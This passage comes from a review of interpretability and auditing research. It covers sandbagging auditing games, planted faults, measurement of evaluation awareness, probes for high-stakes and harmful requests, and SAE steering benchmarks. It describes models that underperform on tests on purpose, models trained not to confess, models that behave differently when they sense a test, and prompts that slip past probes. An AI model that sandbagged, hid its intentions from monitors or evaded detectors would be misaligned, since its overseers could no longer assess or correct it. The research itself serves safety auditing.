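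Nearly every method failed on direct questions about the secret word. Internal tools had done better in an earlier study of the same kind of model, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), where the logit lens and SAEs beat some of the behavioural methods. Cywiński and colleagues had also reported better results for internal tools in an earlier draft. They then realised that they had fine-tuned the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on conversations involving the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made the internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. For the final version, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat.

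### Models that pretend to be weak

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested human investigators against human opponents. The study examined sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. A laboratory that believed the test result might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In the main game, a red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests than they could have, and a blue team had to identify those two.

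In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging the other three. Tossing a coin for each model would give a result that bad or worse about 19% of the time.

The probes had given a clear warning about the missed sandbagger, with high scores across many tests. The blue team didn't trust them and wrote that the sandbagger was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. Its distrust was understandable, because the probes were also set off by harmless verbal quirks that the red team had given some of the models. The blue team had no good way to confirm that the probes were measuring deception, so their correct warning didn't change its decision.

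Relying entirely on the probes would not have won the blue team the game either. The probes gave no useful signal about the other sandbagger, and they cast suspicion on a model that was not sandbagging because the blue team had compared its scores with too narrow a sample of ordinary conversation. Taylor, Black and colleagues estimate that relying on the probes would still have somewhat improved the blue team's predictions.

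In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and then ran the test again. A large jump in the model's score suggests that it already had the ability and was hiding it. This method exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, bringing the team's final score to two out of five. Later analysis showed that it would also have exposed the other sandbagger, but the team had run out of time. The method also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump isn't proof.

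This was the most useful method in the game. The engineer changes the model and then watches what it does. This requires access to the weights, which a purely behavioural tester doesn't have, but the engineer doesn't read the model's activations. An outside auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a model might therefore learn more than one who is only allowed to inspect it.

The rules favoured the probes because the red team could train its models to defeat behavioural detectors but not internal ones. This simulates a company that keeps its internal detectors out of training, as Anthropic says it does. The game had only five models and one blue team, too few to estimate any method's success rate reliably.

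### Planted faults and natural ones

All these experiments use planted faults because checking the results requires knowing the right answer. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by accident. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and others found in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace in a model's activations. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning was much better at identifying the subject of the training than one that used prompts. A fault that arises gradually over months of varied training might leave no such trace.

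Planting a fault can also make behavioural tools look better than they are. AuditBench's best tool, text completion with a helper, reached 86.6% on the easiest models. Those models had been trained into their behaviour on 40,000 documents, so when the agent asked them to continue a document, they could produce text close to those documents. A natural fault usually has no set of documents describing it.

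In other ways, a planted fault may be harder to find than one that arises on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess. The red team in the sandbagging game built underperformance directly into the weights, so its models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A present-day model that decided for itself to underperform might write out its plan where a monitor could read it.

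Researchers can test a method without planting anything in the model if they know which way a change should push the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody can observe whether the model believes it is in a test, but rewriting an artificial prompt as an everyday request should weaken that belief. In all eleven sets of tests that they rewrote, the NLA measured the same amount of awareness or less, although several differences were small enough to be chance. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test also moved the NLA's measure in the expected direction.

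The researchers then compared the NLA with a search of the model's written output. The NLA found awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model had written nothing about being tested. To check for false alarms, they ran the NLA on 50 ordinary coding sessions, and it flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. But in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the text search found more awareness than the NLA did, apparently because the NLA processed only 50 tokens from each long reply.

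A simpler behavioural method is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work, but they prefer the NLA because a model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. Both concerns are sensible. However, the researchers don't report asking the model, so it isn't clear how much the NLA adds.

### Spotting risky conversations

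Detection is an easier problem than auditing because the engineer already knows what to look for. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's mistake could cause serious harm, such as those about medical treatment. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets. The probes' average AUC was above 0.91, about as good as that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that read the same text. The probes used about a millionth of the compute those models did, not counting what Llama needs to answer the user.

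The two methods can differ in usefulness despite their equal AUC, because AUC averages over every threshold and a company has to choose one. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary conversations cause a false alarm, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 conversations in 100,000 are high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and the language model 55, and each would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twenty would be correct, so neither detector should block users by itself.

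A probe is more useful as a first filter. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations the probe was least certain about to a language model, and averaged the two scores. For the same accuracy, this typically took a third to a half as much compute as using the language model on every conversation. The language model still accounts for nearly all the compute, as with Anthropic's jailbreak detectors. The combination also outperformed either method alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

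The probes improved after training on a few dozen examples from the setting where they would be used, and with more examples they outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. The rival language models didn't get the same extra training, so this part of the comparison favours the probes. GPT-4o also labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's labels, even if some were wrong.

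High accuracy also doesn't show that a detector can resist deception. The researchers wrote roughly 100 tricky prompts by hand. A probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, apparently because of the word "emergency", while prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering" could get past it. These tests covered what users write, and the experiment didn't include a model that wants to hide its own intentions. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only by looking inside the model, which would be a much stronger reason to use probes than their lower cost.

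### DeepMind lowers the priority of SAEs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a comparison that helped change its plans. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), in which the field had invested heavily, were useful for any task that could be measured without reference to interpretability. They chose to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested the detectors on new datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

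SAE features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. The researchers had expected them to do well, because a linear probe can use any pattern in the activations, including accidental ones, while a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to go wrong. The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

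Another test suggested that this was because the SAE had discarded some of the information that a probe needs. The team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the original. On the new data, the probe's AUC was 0.048 lower with the standard SAE and 0.039 lower with one trained on chats.

The SAE did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. The linear probe would have learned the same false pattern, so correcting the data made the comparison harder for the SAE. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could reveal similar faults, and that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary detectors brought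 no consistent improvement.

After these results, DeepMind's team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority and turned to other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive. Smith and colleagues say their own results would not have justified the change on their own. They also considered other groups' disappointing results on detection, steering and removing knowledge from models. By the standard used for engineering decisions, their experiment was contributory.

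The decision was about research, though, and gives little support to the view that watching behaviour is enough, because the method that performed best, a linear probe, also reads activations. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probe worked and predicted many practical uses for monitoring that takes little compute. Google later used probes to protect Gemini.

The result may not hold for every task, since Goodfire found that SAE features beat raw activations on Rakuten's real messages. But other work suggests a wider problem with SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew what an SAE should find. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

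### Steering against prompting

One of the results that influenced DeepMind came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They compared ways of making a model bring a given concept into its replies, and ways of detecting that concept in a text. They used two sizes of Gemma 2 and 500 concepts for each layer they studied. For steering, a language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

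score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A fluent reply that is full of references to the bridge but only half answers the question gets 2 for the concept, 1 for answering the question and 2 for fluency, so its overall score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If a reply ignores the question, its rating for answering it is 0, and so is its overall score. This scoring method penalises heavy steering, which can fill a reply with references to the bridge and make it useless.

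| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, and its lead over the internal methods was larger in the bigger model. The simplest internal methods were slightly better than prompting at detection, but this is a modest result because a method that only counts words reached 0.914. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but one of the worst for steering. Anthropic found a similar mismatch when it steered features to reduce bias.

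Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to their feature labels, which were generated automatically and often described single words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by using labelled examples to choose and name the features. Their SAEs then came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark. But LoRA had scored well below prompting in the original results, and an SAE that needs labelled examples loses one of its main advantages.

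AxBench also uses only concepts that are easy to request in a prompt. Anthropic uses steering to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, and prompting might do much worse at this.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be weak tools for acting on a concept somebody has already named, as in AxBench and the search for harmful requests, but are especially good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. This could reconcile the good and bad results. The question-mark feature fits this explanation well, but the auditing experiments fit it less well, because they were searches for something unknown, yet SAEs gave little overall benefit in either AuditBench or the NLA rerun.
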